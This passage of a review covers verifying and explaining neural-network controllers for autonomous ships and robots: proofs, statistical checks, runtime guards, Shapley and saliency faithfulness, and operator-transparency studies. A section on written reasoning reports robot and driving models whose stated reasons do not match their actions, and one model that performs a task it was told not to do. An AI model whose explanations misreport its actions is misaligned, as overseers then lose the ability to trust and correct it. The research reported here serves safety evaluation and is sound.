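| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | One tool proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool proved it; one did so for half the starting speeds |

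Two tools succeeded on the quadrotor. One took 33 seconds, while the other split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour.

The spacecraft problem is the most similar to the docking ship problem. Its network has two layers of 256 units and was also trained by reinforcement learning. The spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away in each of two directions and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches. It did so in simulations, but the set of states that one tool computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved shape of the speed limit. Another difficulty is that a spacecraft at the nearest starting point and the highest starting speed is less than a centimetre a second below the limit, so even slightly loose bounds cross it.

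The docking network is small enough for these tools. But a docking run can last 2,500 steps, five times as many as in the longest problem in the table, and a model of a real harbour would also need to include wind and current.

A network's design and training affect how hard it is to prove anything about it. In another of the twelve problems, two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. One tool took 412 seconds to prove the safety of the ordinary network, trained on single points, and 2.3 seconds for the other, trained on whole sets of states.

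Kresse and colleagues went further and changed the type of controller. Theirs divides the range of every input into intervals, which sorts all possible states into a finite number of cells, and gives each cell one fixed command. The controller is an electronic circuit of yes-or-no operations, and the verification tool can look up its exact command instead of bounding it. When a proof fails, their program works backwards to find an earlier step at which a different command would have kept the system safe. It then changes the command only in the affected cells.

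On a spacecraft-docking task from the same competition series, they certified three such controllers all the way to docking. In the controller that had behaved unsafely most often, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. This is some of the best evidence for relying on proofs, because these circuits are not designed for people to read and the guarantee does not depend on anyone reading them.

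In the same study, a controller for a simulated car had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, which puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The analysis still found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the runs had missed a rare fault or the bounds had been too loose. Changing 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, was enough to certify the car.

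### What "statistically verified" guarantees

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) offer a weaker guarantee that is much easier to obtain in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*. They trained small networks to balance a cart-pole and to fly a quadrotor, then tested them in simulation on random scenarios, each with a starting state from a defined region and a sequence of disturbances. If a network broke a safety limit or its performance fell below the guaranteed level, the program added that scenario to the training set, retrained the network and restarted the check. Each time a network passed, the program enlarged the region and repeated the check.

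A network that passes is "statistically verified", meaning that we can be 99% confident it fails in at most 1% of scenarios drawn in the same way and run for a fixed length of time in the same simulator. By the arithmetic for clean dockings, 459 scenarios in a row without a failure would support that claim. At 20 dockings a day, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure every five days on average. The method is a form of testing, despite its name, and unlike a proof it allows for unsafe states inside the verified region.

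The check does distinguish good networks from bad ones. Four networks trained with common reinforcement learning methods all failed it. Even in the smaller starting region, they broke safety limits in 2.6% to 14% of cart-pole scenarios and 5% to 48% of quadrotor scenarios.

Curcio and colleagues found that their regions were larger than the ones they could certify mathematically for a simple linear controller, by 6 times for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. The quadrotor figure is so high because it compares volumes in twelve dimensions. In both cases, the region was about 57% wider on average in each direction.

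### A guard for the docking network

Runtime assurance shifts the burden of proof from the network to something simpler. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which control engineers developed in the 1990s and which is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex. On the docking ship it would work like this:

1. The network proposes a thruster command. A monitor measures the ship's position and speed and forecasts where the command could take the ship before the next check.
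2. The monitor applies a switching condition: from every one of those forecast states, could the backup controller still prevent a hard collision? If so, the command goes to the thrusters.
3. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup controller takes over. It slows the ship and holds it in place.
4. Once the ship is well clear of the limit, the monitor can return control to the network.

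The condition must trigger early. Kresse and colleagues use the term losing set for the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable, such as a car that has not hit anything yet but is going too fast to brake in time. For a ship heading straight for the quay at speed *v*, with thrusters that take *t* seconds to reverse and then slow it by *a* metres a second every second, the stopping distance is

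*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

If *t* is 5 and *a* is 0.05, a ship moving at 1 metre a second needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres, and one moving at half that speed needs 5 metres. The monitor has to switch before the distance falls to this figure plus a margin for measurement errors and the ship's movement between checks.

A guard that prevented all contact would also stop the ship from berthing. The condition therefore has to allow gentle contact, for instance by requiring that the backup controller can bring the ship's speed below 0.1 metres a second before contact.

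This argument does not depend on the network's weights. A guard that works will work with any network, so engineers can retrain the network every month without collecting four years of safety evidence again. They still have to test whether the new version docks well and how often it triggers the guard. Proofs about the network itself do not carry over to a retrained version, but a computer can rerun them, often within hours.

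The US Air Force has flown a guard of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up, and then gives control back to the pilot. It has saved several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. It guards against a pilot's errors rather than a network's, but it too works without an explanation of why the pilot is flying towards the ground.

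That system can climb, which is almost always safe, but a ship near a quay has no equivalent manoeuvre. A ship in open water can usually stop, but if it stops its thrusters three metres from a quay, with moored boats on both sides and a wind blowing towards the wall, it drifts into the wall or a boat. The docking ship's bow thruster can push with at most 50 kilonewtons. If the wind pushes the bow harder than that, the backup controller may not be able to hold the ship off without turning it. The losing set then reaches far out into the harbour, and the last safe moment to intervene may be before the ship enters.

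A backup controller for the final metres would therefore have to be a capable docking system, perhaps like the conventional one on the Trondheim ferry. It would use the same thrusters as the network and probably the same position sensors, so one broken sensor could cause errors in the network, the monitor and the backup together. If the backup docks as well as the network, then under Rudin's rule it would be better to use the backup all the time.

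### Writing the property down

Proofs and guards both require someone to state what "safe" means. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that asking a system to behave "as desired" is full of ambiguity, and describe the languages engineers use to remove it. Signal temporal logic, for example, combines measurements with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A speed limit near the quay becomes

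always (distance < 5 m ⇒ speed ≤ 0.2 m/s)

A ship that never leaves open water satisfies this property, so the engineers need a second one, such as "the ship reaches the berth within 30 minutes". The docking network's designers had to add a term to its reward function for a similar reason.

Experts can also write down a property that turns out to be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, and found that it could in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Without knowing this, an approver might have rejected 35 networks for harmless behaviour. However, an approver who accepts such a reason has to be sure it isn't just an excuse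 for a failed proof.

The collision rules are even harder to formalize because they use terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship". An engineer could replace "ample time" with "at least six minutes before the closest approach", and a tool could then check a controller against it. But the proof would show only that the controller meets the six-minute threshold, not that it follows the rule. Six minutes may be impossible in a narrow channel and too late for a large tanker at sea. The rules also allow a ship to depart from them to avoid immediate danger, so any fixed formula would need exceptions that nobody can list in full.

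This objection is weaker for docking than for collision avoidance. Limits on speed, distance and thrust cover much of what can go wrong at a quay, and they are easy to write as formulas. Choosing how to pass a fishing fleet involves judgements that are hard to write that way. Proofs could still guarantee a minimum distance between ships, but tests and experienced mariners would have to assess those judgements.

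### What a proof assumes about the ship and its sensors

A closed-loop proof applies to a model of the vehicle, and small differences in the model can reverse the result. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network updates its command 20 times a second. A fourth tool could only model continuous updates, and in that model the same network broke the limits. In a problem with two aircraft, the result depended on the model of the pilot. For one starting rate of descent, the aircraft kept a safe height difference if the pilot responded to the advice with a mid-range acceleration, but not if the pilot chose the least helpful acceleration the model allowed.

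Curcio and colleagues flew a quadrotor through a series of waypoints in an indoor cage, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. The mathematically certified linear controller completed the course in still air but failed with the fan on. The researchers attribute the failure mainly to differences between the real drone and the model behind the certificate. The two statistically verified networks completed the course in both conditions, and the one trained with random noise had the lowest average tracking error.

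Statistical verification did not make up for a poor match with reality either. Networks from the first stage of training passed the same check over a smaller region, but both drone networks crashed or failed to finish in a more detailed simulator, and one of the two cart-pole networks failed on the real machine.

A runtime guard also depends on a model. In the stopping example, if a wind from behind cut the ship's deceleration from 0.05 to 0.03 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 1 metre a second would grow from 15 to almost 22 metres. A guard that relied on the original figure would switch too late. Engineers can protect against this by assuming the worst wind, current and thruster delay they expect, but the guard will then interrupt more dockings that would have gone well.

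Proofs are also harder to apply to camera input. A distance range such as 5 to 50 metres from the quay is easy to state, but no one can write down a range of pixel values that includes every view of a quay in rain, glare and darkness and excludes everything else. Researchers usually prove instead that a network's answer stays the same under tiny changes to one image. One set of problems in the 2026 open-loop competition includes movements of an indoor robot's camera by a hundredth of a millimetre, and a proof for such small movements gives little assurance about a camera on a rolling ship.

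Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. In an aircraft taxiing problem, this brings the combined network back to four inputs with simple ranges: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. But the proof then covers only the images that the second network can generate, and a real runway may look different. Proofs about the docking ship have a similar limit, because the distance its sensors report may differ from the true distance to the quay. The nine named inputs make proofs about the network possible, but those proofs don't show that the inputs are accurate.

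### Whether understanding helps to choose what to prove

Engineers can work out many important properties without looking inside a network. For example, physics, accident reports and seafarers' experience all suggest that a ship shouldn't approach a quay too fast. Interpretability could help more with faults that nobody has thought of, such as the wildfire tree never sending its drones south or east. Once someone has noticed this fault, an obvious next step is to check that other controllers, including ones that nobody can read, can send drones to a fire in any direction.

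Verification can reveal something about a network's behaviour. A counterexample is a specific state in which a fault occurs, which developers can replay and study. In Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control task, the repairs clustered near the boundary beyond which the car could no longer avoid a crash, even though the program was not given that boundary in that run. A developer could see from this where the original controller had gone wrong.

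The two approaches could also work together on the docking network. Suppose a model tree or SHAP scores suggest that the bow thrust depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle even when the obstacle is far away. An engineer can then ask whether, with the other inputs fixed, moving an obstacle from 150 to 200 metres away can ever change the bow thrust by more than 5 kilonewtons. To answer this, a tool has to compare two copies of the network. Katz and colleagues could do this only for small networks in 2017, but the problem format introduced in 2026 allows several networks in one question. If the tool finds a state where the thrust changes by more than that, the suspicion is confirmed with an actual case. If it proves that no such state exists, the engineer knows the explanation was misleading on this point without having to trust the tree or the scores.

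## Do explanations describe the network correctly?

An explanation can have perfect fidelity, matching every command of the network, and still give the wrong reason.

Suppose a policy has two inputs and outputs input 1, and the two inputs are equal in all the recorded data. A surrogate that outputs input 2 matches every recorded command, and so does one that outputs the average of the two. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these surrogates from the policy. Their outputs differ from the policy's only when the inputs differ, for instance because the sensor behind input 2 sticks at zero. The policy then still outputs input 1, while the surrogate that copies input 2 outputs zero. An engineer who relied on that surrogate would wrongly blame the stuck sensor for the policy's commands.

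Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the network would do if one input changed and the others stayed the same, so testing it requires changing that input.

### Three ways to divide the credit

Shapley values alone do not show whether an explanation describes the network correctly, because they come in several forms. Every form uses the expected output when only some inputs are known, but each calculates it differently. Suppose a network has two inputs, both are 10, and both average 0 in the data. If the output is 10 and the starting expectation is 0, the forms can divide that difference of 10 between the inputs in different ways.

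The usual form, the marginal one, treats the inputs as independent. If only input 2 is known, input 1 still averages 0, and so does the output. Input 1 therefore gets all 10 points, whichever input comes first. The conditional form uses the correlation in the data. If input 2 is 10, input 1 must also be 10, so knowing either input raises the expected output to 10. Whichever input comes first gets 10 points and the other gets 0, so each averages 5.

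The causal form is based on what would happen if somebody set the known quantities to their values in the real world and everything that depends on them responded. If input 1 causes input 2, setting input 2 to 10 leaves input 1 at its average, so input 1 gets a credit of 10 and input 2 gets 0. If input 2 causes input 1, each gets 5.

| Form | Question it answers | Credit to inputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
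| Marginal | What happens to the output if only this number changes on its way into the network? | 10 and 0 |
| Conditional | How much does knowing this number help to predict the output? | 5 and 5 |
| Causal | What happens to the output if this quantity changes in the world, along with everything it affects? | 10 and 0, or 5 and 5 |

None of these answers is wrong, but only the marginal one describes the network alone. An operator may well prefer the causal one. For example, if wind pushes the ship towards the berth, it also reduces the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the operator wants to know the combined effect.

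Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a small robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The network has eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper. They recorded 15 runs on the real arm and explained the network's outputs at three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. The causal form required them to specify which inputs affect which, so they put the joint angles before the two distances, because moving the joints moves the gripper, and put the lever's current angle last.

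The marginal form generally gave more credit to the distances, while the causal form gave more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling, the marginal form gave the two distances over half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. At the moment of grasping, the causal form gave the lever's current angle the least credit overall. Remman and colleagues found this curious, since the arm needs information about where the lever is, and suspected that the method had passed some of the lever's credit to inputs earlier in the order. The software also required them to include a link they doubted, from the joint angles to the gripper's opening.

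They concluded that causal knowledge can produce explanations that agree better with human intuition. Such agreement is a reasonable aim for a display, but it is not evidence that the explanations describe the network correctly. The joint angles and the distances contain much of the same information, so the network could be relying mainly on either. Feeding it altered distances with the true joint angles would help show which, but the study did not run this test.

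### Tests of saliency maps

For networks that take in images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the output. Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely when this is done. Some methods passed this test, but some popular ones produced nearly the same map as before, so they were mostly tracing edges in the image.

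Atrey, Clary and Jensen applied a different test to game-playing policies in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). In Breakout, saliency maps had highlighted the tunnel a player drills through a wall of bricks, which suggested the policy had learned to aim for tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel to another part of the wall, the highlighting did not reliably move with it.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps of learned policies as mainly exploratory, with little systematic or quantitative analysis. Better checks exist for image classifiers. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), researchers removed pixels from 200 images in order of their supposed importance and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. They compared a method whose maps fitted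 tightly around the fingers with one whose maps spread over the whole hand and beyond. The tighter maps were less faithful to what the network used. When the network was given only the region they highlighted, its confidence fell by 97% on average, because it had also been using the surroundings.

Recent work on robots suggests the same. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compares saliency maps from three policies trained to imitate demonstrations. The maps that looked most sensible to people came from a policy without memory, yet none of the training methods tested made that policy more robust to changed backgrounds. The maps from the more robust policies highlighted details people would consider trivial. The comparison uses a few selected examples from one task, so it is only a reason to be cautious about judging a policy by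 how sensible its map looks.

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable case. Three policies learned in simulation to drive a small robot around a model town. On the physical roads of the model, two of them relied on less consistent parts of the image and stopped early, while the third relied on more stable parts and performed better. The researchers still warn that a plausible map of the parts a policy relies on does not guarantee successful control.

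### Reading off the exact formula

Woods, Ryan and Alexander, of the University of York, want to avoid approximations altogether. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), they derive explanations from the network itself, using the fact that a ReLU network applies a linear formula within each region of its input space. The UK Hydrographic Office helped fund the work, which is intended for autonomous ships, among other uses.

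The tiny network used earlier to illustrate proofs shows how this works:

*y* = ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

At *x* = 0.5 both units are on, so *y* = 2*x* − (*x* + 1) = *x* − 1. This formula is exact while both units are on, which requires 2*x* > 0 and *x* + 1 > 0. Both conditions hold exactly when *x* > 0, so the complete explanation is "*x* is above 0, and there *y* = *x* − 1". Between −1 and 0 only the second unit is on, so *y* = −*x* − 1. Below −1 both are off, so *y* = 0.

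For a larger network, a program does the same in four steps:

1. It runs the network on the current state and records which units are on.
2. It writes one linear inequality for each unit, stating the condition for that unit to stay on or off.
3. It adds inequalities for the chosen output to score higher than the alternatives.
4. It tests each inequality against the rest and deletes the redundant ones.

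The docking network has 800 hidden units, so a program would start with 800 inequalities, each on a weighted sum of the nine inputs. Inside the region they define, each of the five commands is calculated from one formula with nine coefficients and a constant, and a fixed, known function then squeezes the result into the range −1 to 1. Unlike the model trees built by Gjærum and colleagues, this formula has no approximation error. In the example with two identical inputs, the formula would have a coefficient of 1 for input 1 and 0 for input 2, showing that the network uses only input 1.

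Woods and colleagues also explain why a network did not choose a different action. Suppose a boat turns to port when *y* is negative and to starboard when it is positive. At *x* = −0.5 the boat turns to port, and no state in that region would make it turn to starboard. The program therefore switches units one at a time and finds that a starboard turn is possible with the first unit on, where *x* is above 0. It then reports that *x* is not above 0, which is the condition separating the two regions. This is true but incomplete, because the boat turns to starboard only when *x* exceeds 1 and would still turn to port at *x* = 0.5.

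This search can become very long. The docking network has 800 on-off patterns that differ from the current one in a single unit, 319,600 that differ in two and about 85 million that differ in three. Many match no possible state, but the program has to check each one to find out. Woods and colleagues expect the search to end quickly in practice, though their paper is theoretical and reports no timings. They wrote the method for networks that choose among fixed options, so a question about a docking command would have to be rephrased as something like "why not less than 10 kilonewtons?"

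### How far one formula reaches

A formula helps to predict the next command only if the ship is still in the same region, or close to it. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted how often control policies change formula. They trained networks of 32 to 192 hidden units, mostly on simulated walking and swimming robots, with the same algorithm that trained the docking network. Random straight lines through the input space crossed roughly one region boundary per hidden unit. Training raised the number of crossings along the final policy's path by only about 50%, so the policies had not divided the states they visit most into especially small regions.

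If the docking network is similar, a straight line through its inputs would cross about 800 region boundaries. That is far fewer than the theoretical maximum of 2⁸⁰⁰ regions, but still far too many formulas to read. A single run spans only part of that distance, but its path bends and may return to regions it has left. Neither study counted the formulas used during a docking.

Crossing one boundary is usually harmless because a ReLU network's output never jumps, so the old formula is still nearly right just beyond the boundary. A model tree's commands, by contrast, can change abruptly from one leaf to the next. The effect of an input on the ReLU network's output can still change at every boundary, and after several crossings, more sideways speed might reduce the bow thrust where it previously increased it. A program can easily detect a crossing by checking the next state against the inequalities,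 and compute a new formula if any of them fails.

The main difficulty is making the result understandable to a person. Woods and colleagues concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because they contain so many complex conditions. They suggest listing the lowest and highest value of each input in the region instead. This is shorter, but regions usually have slanted sides, so some states within all the listed ranges lie outside the region and follow a different formula. They also propose training networks with more zero weights, and want seafarers and regulators to try out the explanations.

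### Changing the inside of a robot model

The York method covers only networks made of linear layers and ReLU units, which excludes most large robot models. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, which often has billions of parameters, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers study these models by finding something inside that seems to represent a concept, changing it and observing what the robot does.

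Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from individual neurons. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running result, scaled by how active the neuron is. They translated these lists into the words they make most likely, and found neurons that favoured words such as "slow" and "calm". They then held a small group of related neurons at a fixed level of activity while the model ran. In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in the model OpenVLA moved the gripper 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones.

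They also tried this on a real UR5 arm controlled by another model, with ten runs for each setting. Activating "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower than any other setting did, and activating "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. But activating "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference compared with no intervention. Activating random neurons also changed little, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters. In the speed test, however, the arm executed only the unmodified commands, and the researchers calculated how the steered model would have moved it.

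These experiments show that the neurons can slow the arm down, but not that the model uses them when it slows the arm by itself. To test that, researchers would have to switch the neurons off in situations where the arm normally slows and see whether it still slows.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a much larger change. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. In simulation, the model π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. GR00T N1.5 did so 57% of the time and SmolVLA 52%. On a real UR10e arm, π0.5 switched to the inserted task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched without an insertion, and it switched once in 48 runs when the inserted activity was random but equally strong.

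The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, even when nothing was there. Grant and colleagues infer that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why such models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The result supports this less strongly than it appears to, because they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements at every step, so little of the new scene could still affect where the arm went. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position. The experiment shows that those layers contain coordinates, but not that the model normally ignores the scene.

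Two other results from the same study matter more for anyone relying on an explanation. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which kind of instruction they had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials, so the model contained the information but did not act on it.

The other result shows that even a close match to a network's internal activity can miss what determines its behaviour. It concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features that people hope to name. One version reproduced over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but when the researchers put this reconstruction back into the model, the model's success rate fell from 90% to 3%. The autoencoder had averaged over successive movements and lost the distinction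 between approaching an object and handling it.

Grant and colleagues report that other groups have since steered which object a real robot arm picks up. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) extends the work by locating where two of these models process language.

### When a robot writes down its reasons

Some VLA models write a short explanation before they move, such as "the gripper is empty, so grasp the pot". In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They point out that an explanation can fit both the scene and the movement without reflecting that choice, because the model may have computed the movement without using the text.

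Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this by replacing the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, in 100 simulated runs. The arm succeeded in 86% of runs with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences could be due to chance. The edits changed the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the new text implied.

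In a larger set of runs, the gripper moved as the model's text stated 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and barely moved in the remaining 76%. Some of the 76% may not contradict the text, since the arm may still have been on its way to the object. The opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the text. After the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

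The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 did much better. Karnik and colleagues used a second model to detect and correct faulty reasoning as Alpamayo wrote it. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, Alpamayo had taken the straight lane's green light as its own. When the researchers corrected this, the car slowed for the yellow arrow that applied to it.

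Foutter and colleagues reported less encouraging results for Alpamayo. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo gave an appropriate reason and a matching manoeuvre in under 5% of cases, and a planner they had trained for consistency did so in only 7.6%. In one scene, Alpamayo generated an explanation that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. None of the models had been trained on generated images, so these rates probably understate how well they would respond to real hazards.

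Whether written reasoning affects a model's actions seems to depend on how the model is built and trained. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) finds that the reasoning strongly affects the decision when the model has to produce it as a step toward the action. In *ARC* (2026), the part of a robot model that generates movements paid little attention to the text after ordinary training, and more after training on text that linked each action to its intended effect. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reported that only teaching a model to imitate written reasoning was no better than leaving the reasoning out. Its developers therefore added training that rewarded success at the task, but tests by Karnik and colleagues suggest that this did not make the text a reliable guide to what the gripper does.

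### What could carry weight in a safety argument

Explanations that come directly from the deployed network are the most likely to describe it correctly. An exact formula holds throughout its region, and a counterfactual tested on the network is true of the state it was tested for. An independently written program can check either one. Both kinds of explanation support only narrow claims, such as "in this region, more speed towards the quay always means more reverse thrust". An approver who needs the claim to hold for the whole harbour needs a proof that covers every region.

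Feature attributions and surrogates should first have to pass a test with a known answer. Developers could train several docking networks with the obstacle-distance input disconnected, so that it cannot affect any command. An explanation fails if it still gives this input credit. Marginal Shapley values would pass automatically, but a model tree might not, because this input is correlated with the distance to the berth. Methods that pass should then have to predict how the intact network's commands change when someone alters one input, in states the method has not seen and especially in runs where the network fails. The developers would have to set the permitted error in advance, at perhaps 2 kilonewtons for the bow thruster. Until a method passes both tests, developers can use its explanations to decide what to test, but not as evidence that the ship is safe.

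Developers need to test written reasons and named internal features on the moving machine. Changing the reason or feature should change the behaviour in the predicted direction, removing it should remove the behaviour, and a random change of the same size should do neither. Alpamayo partly meets this standard in simulation, but DeepThinkVLA clearly does not. Developers would also have to repeat the test after every retraining, because the retrained network can dock a ship in the same way for different reasons.

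## Do explanations help people supervise?

Even a correct explanation of a docking command makes the ship safer only if somebody uses it to make a better decision. The supervising officer has to decide whether to leave the network in charge or take over. The officer's trust is calibrated if it matches how well the network performs, so that the officer relies on it when it is right and takes over when it is wrong.

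Raising trust is a different aim, and it can make supervision worse. Suppose a docking network goes wrong in 10 of every 1,000 dockings. A wary officer takes over in 9 of the 10 bad dockings, but also in 99 of the 990 good ones. The designers then add a reassuring display, and the officer takes over in only 5 of the bad dockings and 10 of the good ones. A questionnaire would show higher trust, and the officer would interrupt far fewer dockings, but missed faults would rise from one to five.

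Wariness can also cause accidents, because people make mistakes when they take over. If every missed fault and one in 100 takeovers cause an accident, the wary officer has about two accidents and the trusting one about five. The reassuring display would make the ship safer only if more than about 4% of takeovers ended in an accident.

A test of a display has to measure how often people go along with the system when it is right and how often they do so when it is wrong, but few experiments report both rates.

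### Understanding the system's plan

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 navigators to interpret what a system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations. They compared four levels of transparency and two levels of complexity.

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes displays for such an experiment. The simplest display draws the ship's planned track on a radar screen and states, for example, that the ship will give way by turning 12 degrees to starboard. A second layer adds the reasoning by marking the ship on a collision course in red and another relevant ship in orange, and by showing where there is room to manoeuvre. A third layer adds the inputs, including every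 ship detected and the state of the sensors.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness (how well they perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next) without increasing their mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning in both simple and complex traffic. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in applying the results where time is short.

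*Public defense*, the University of South-Eastern Norway's announcement of van de Merwe's doctoral defence, goes further and states that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene. The experiment measured understanding, workload and speed of comprehension. A navigator who understands the plan is probably better able to reject a bad one, but the experiment did not test whether navigators would do so.

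*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reported more mixed results. In a simulator, nautical students and licensed navigators tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. They preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve every aspect of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This is a concern because a display that makes people more passive could lead them to accept more of the system's bad decisions as well as its good ones.

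### Spotting wrong advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured both rates with psychology students playing a simple computer game. Two ships approach each other. After 16 seconds, a decision aid recommends turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the player has eight seconds to pause the game and choose.

In the second of two experiments, first reported in *When Transparency Fails* (2022), a decision aid gave each of 56 students 32 recommendations to turn, eight of which were wrong. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation.

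| | Confidence shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Average trust, out of 10 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. If anything, the display made students worse at telling good advice from bad, as the gap between the first two rows shrank from 23 percentage points to 16. But with only about 28 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

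The aid's confidence figures were also not very informative. It displayed 65 to 69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was right 59% of the time, and 75 to 80% on the easiest, where it was always right. A student who trusted these figures would have had little reason to treat the two cases differently, so a better display might have worked.

Oddly, students who followed the wrong advice passed farther from the other ship, at 56 to 58 pixels on average, compared with about 21 for those who rejected it. The advice counted as wrong because the turn it recommended scored worse on safety, efficiency and the collision rules combined, but rejecting it apparently did not make the encounter safer. A docking officer who fails to reject a bad command may hit the quay, so the game is a poor stand-in for that task.

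In the other experiment, the researchers told 72 students before they started that the aid took the collision rules into account, including when it recommended a left turn that went against the usual rule. These students followed correct left-turn advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment without this explanation. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. Calibrated trust should produce this pattern, but the researchers had also changed the aid to take the rules into account, so the explanation may not be the cause. They also give the earlier 48% figure as 63% elsewhere in the paper, which would mean that students' use of correct left-turn advice did not improve.

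Explaining a controller to officers during their training deserves a better test, because it takes no time away from decisions at sea. For example, an officer could learn beforehand that the docking network was trained in a simulator without wind or current, and that even gentle contact with the quay counted as a failure.

### Results from drones and power plants

Experiments outside shipping are somewhat more encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 of them, about half from the military. In six, people responded to a system's proposals, and some of these six found that transparency helped participants accept more correct proposals and reject more wrong ones. Only two of the 17 found that transparency increased mental workload. Twelve used participants without expertise in the task,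 usually students or local residents.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent whose advice was wrong in three of eight missions. When the agent disclosed more about its reasoning, participants performed better and trusted it more, without responding more slowly. In tasks like this one, people can check a plan against facts such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities. They have nothing to check in a confidence figure, which may be why it did not help the students in the ship game.

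The most relevant warning comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, in which Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what individual automatic components were doing, and operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and found the work less demanding. In the third, an automatic system ran the start-up of the whole plant, and extra screens showed its activities. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these screens noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant's information less often, and their situation awareness did not improve.

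The docking network resembles the third case because it does the whole job and its explanations would probably appear on an extra screen. An officer would have to look away from the quay to read them.

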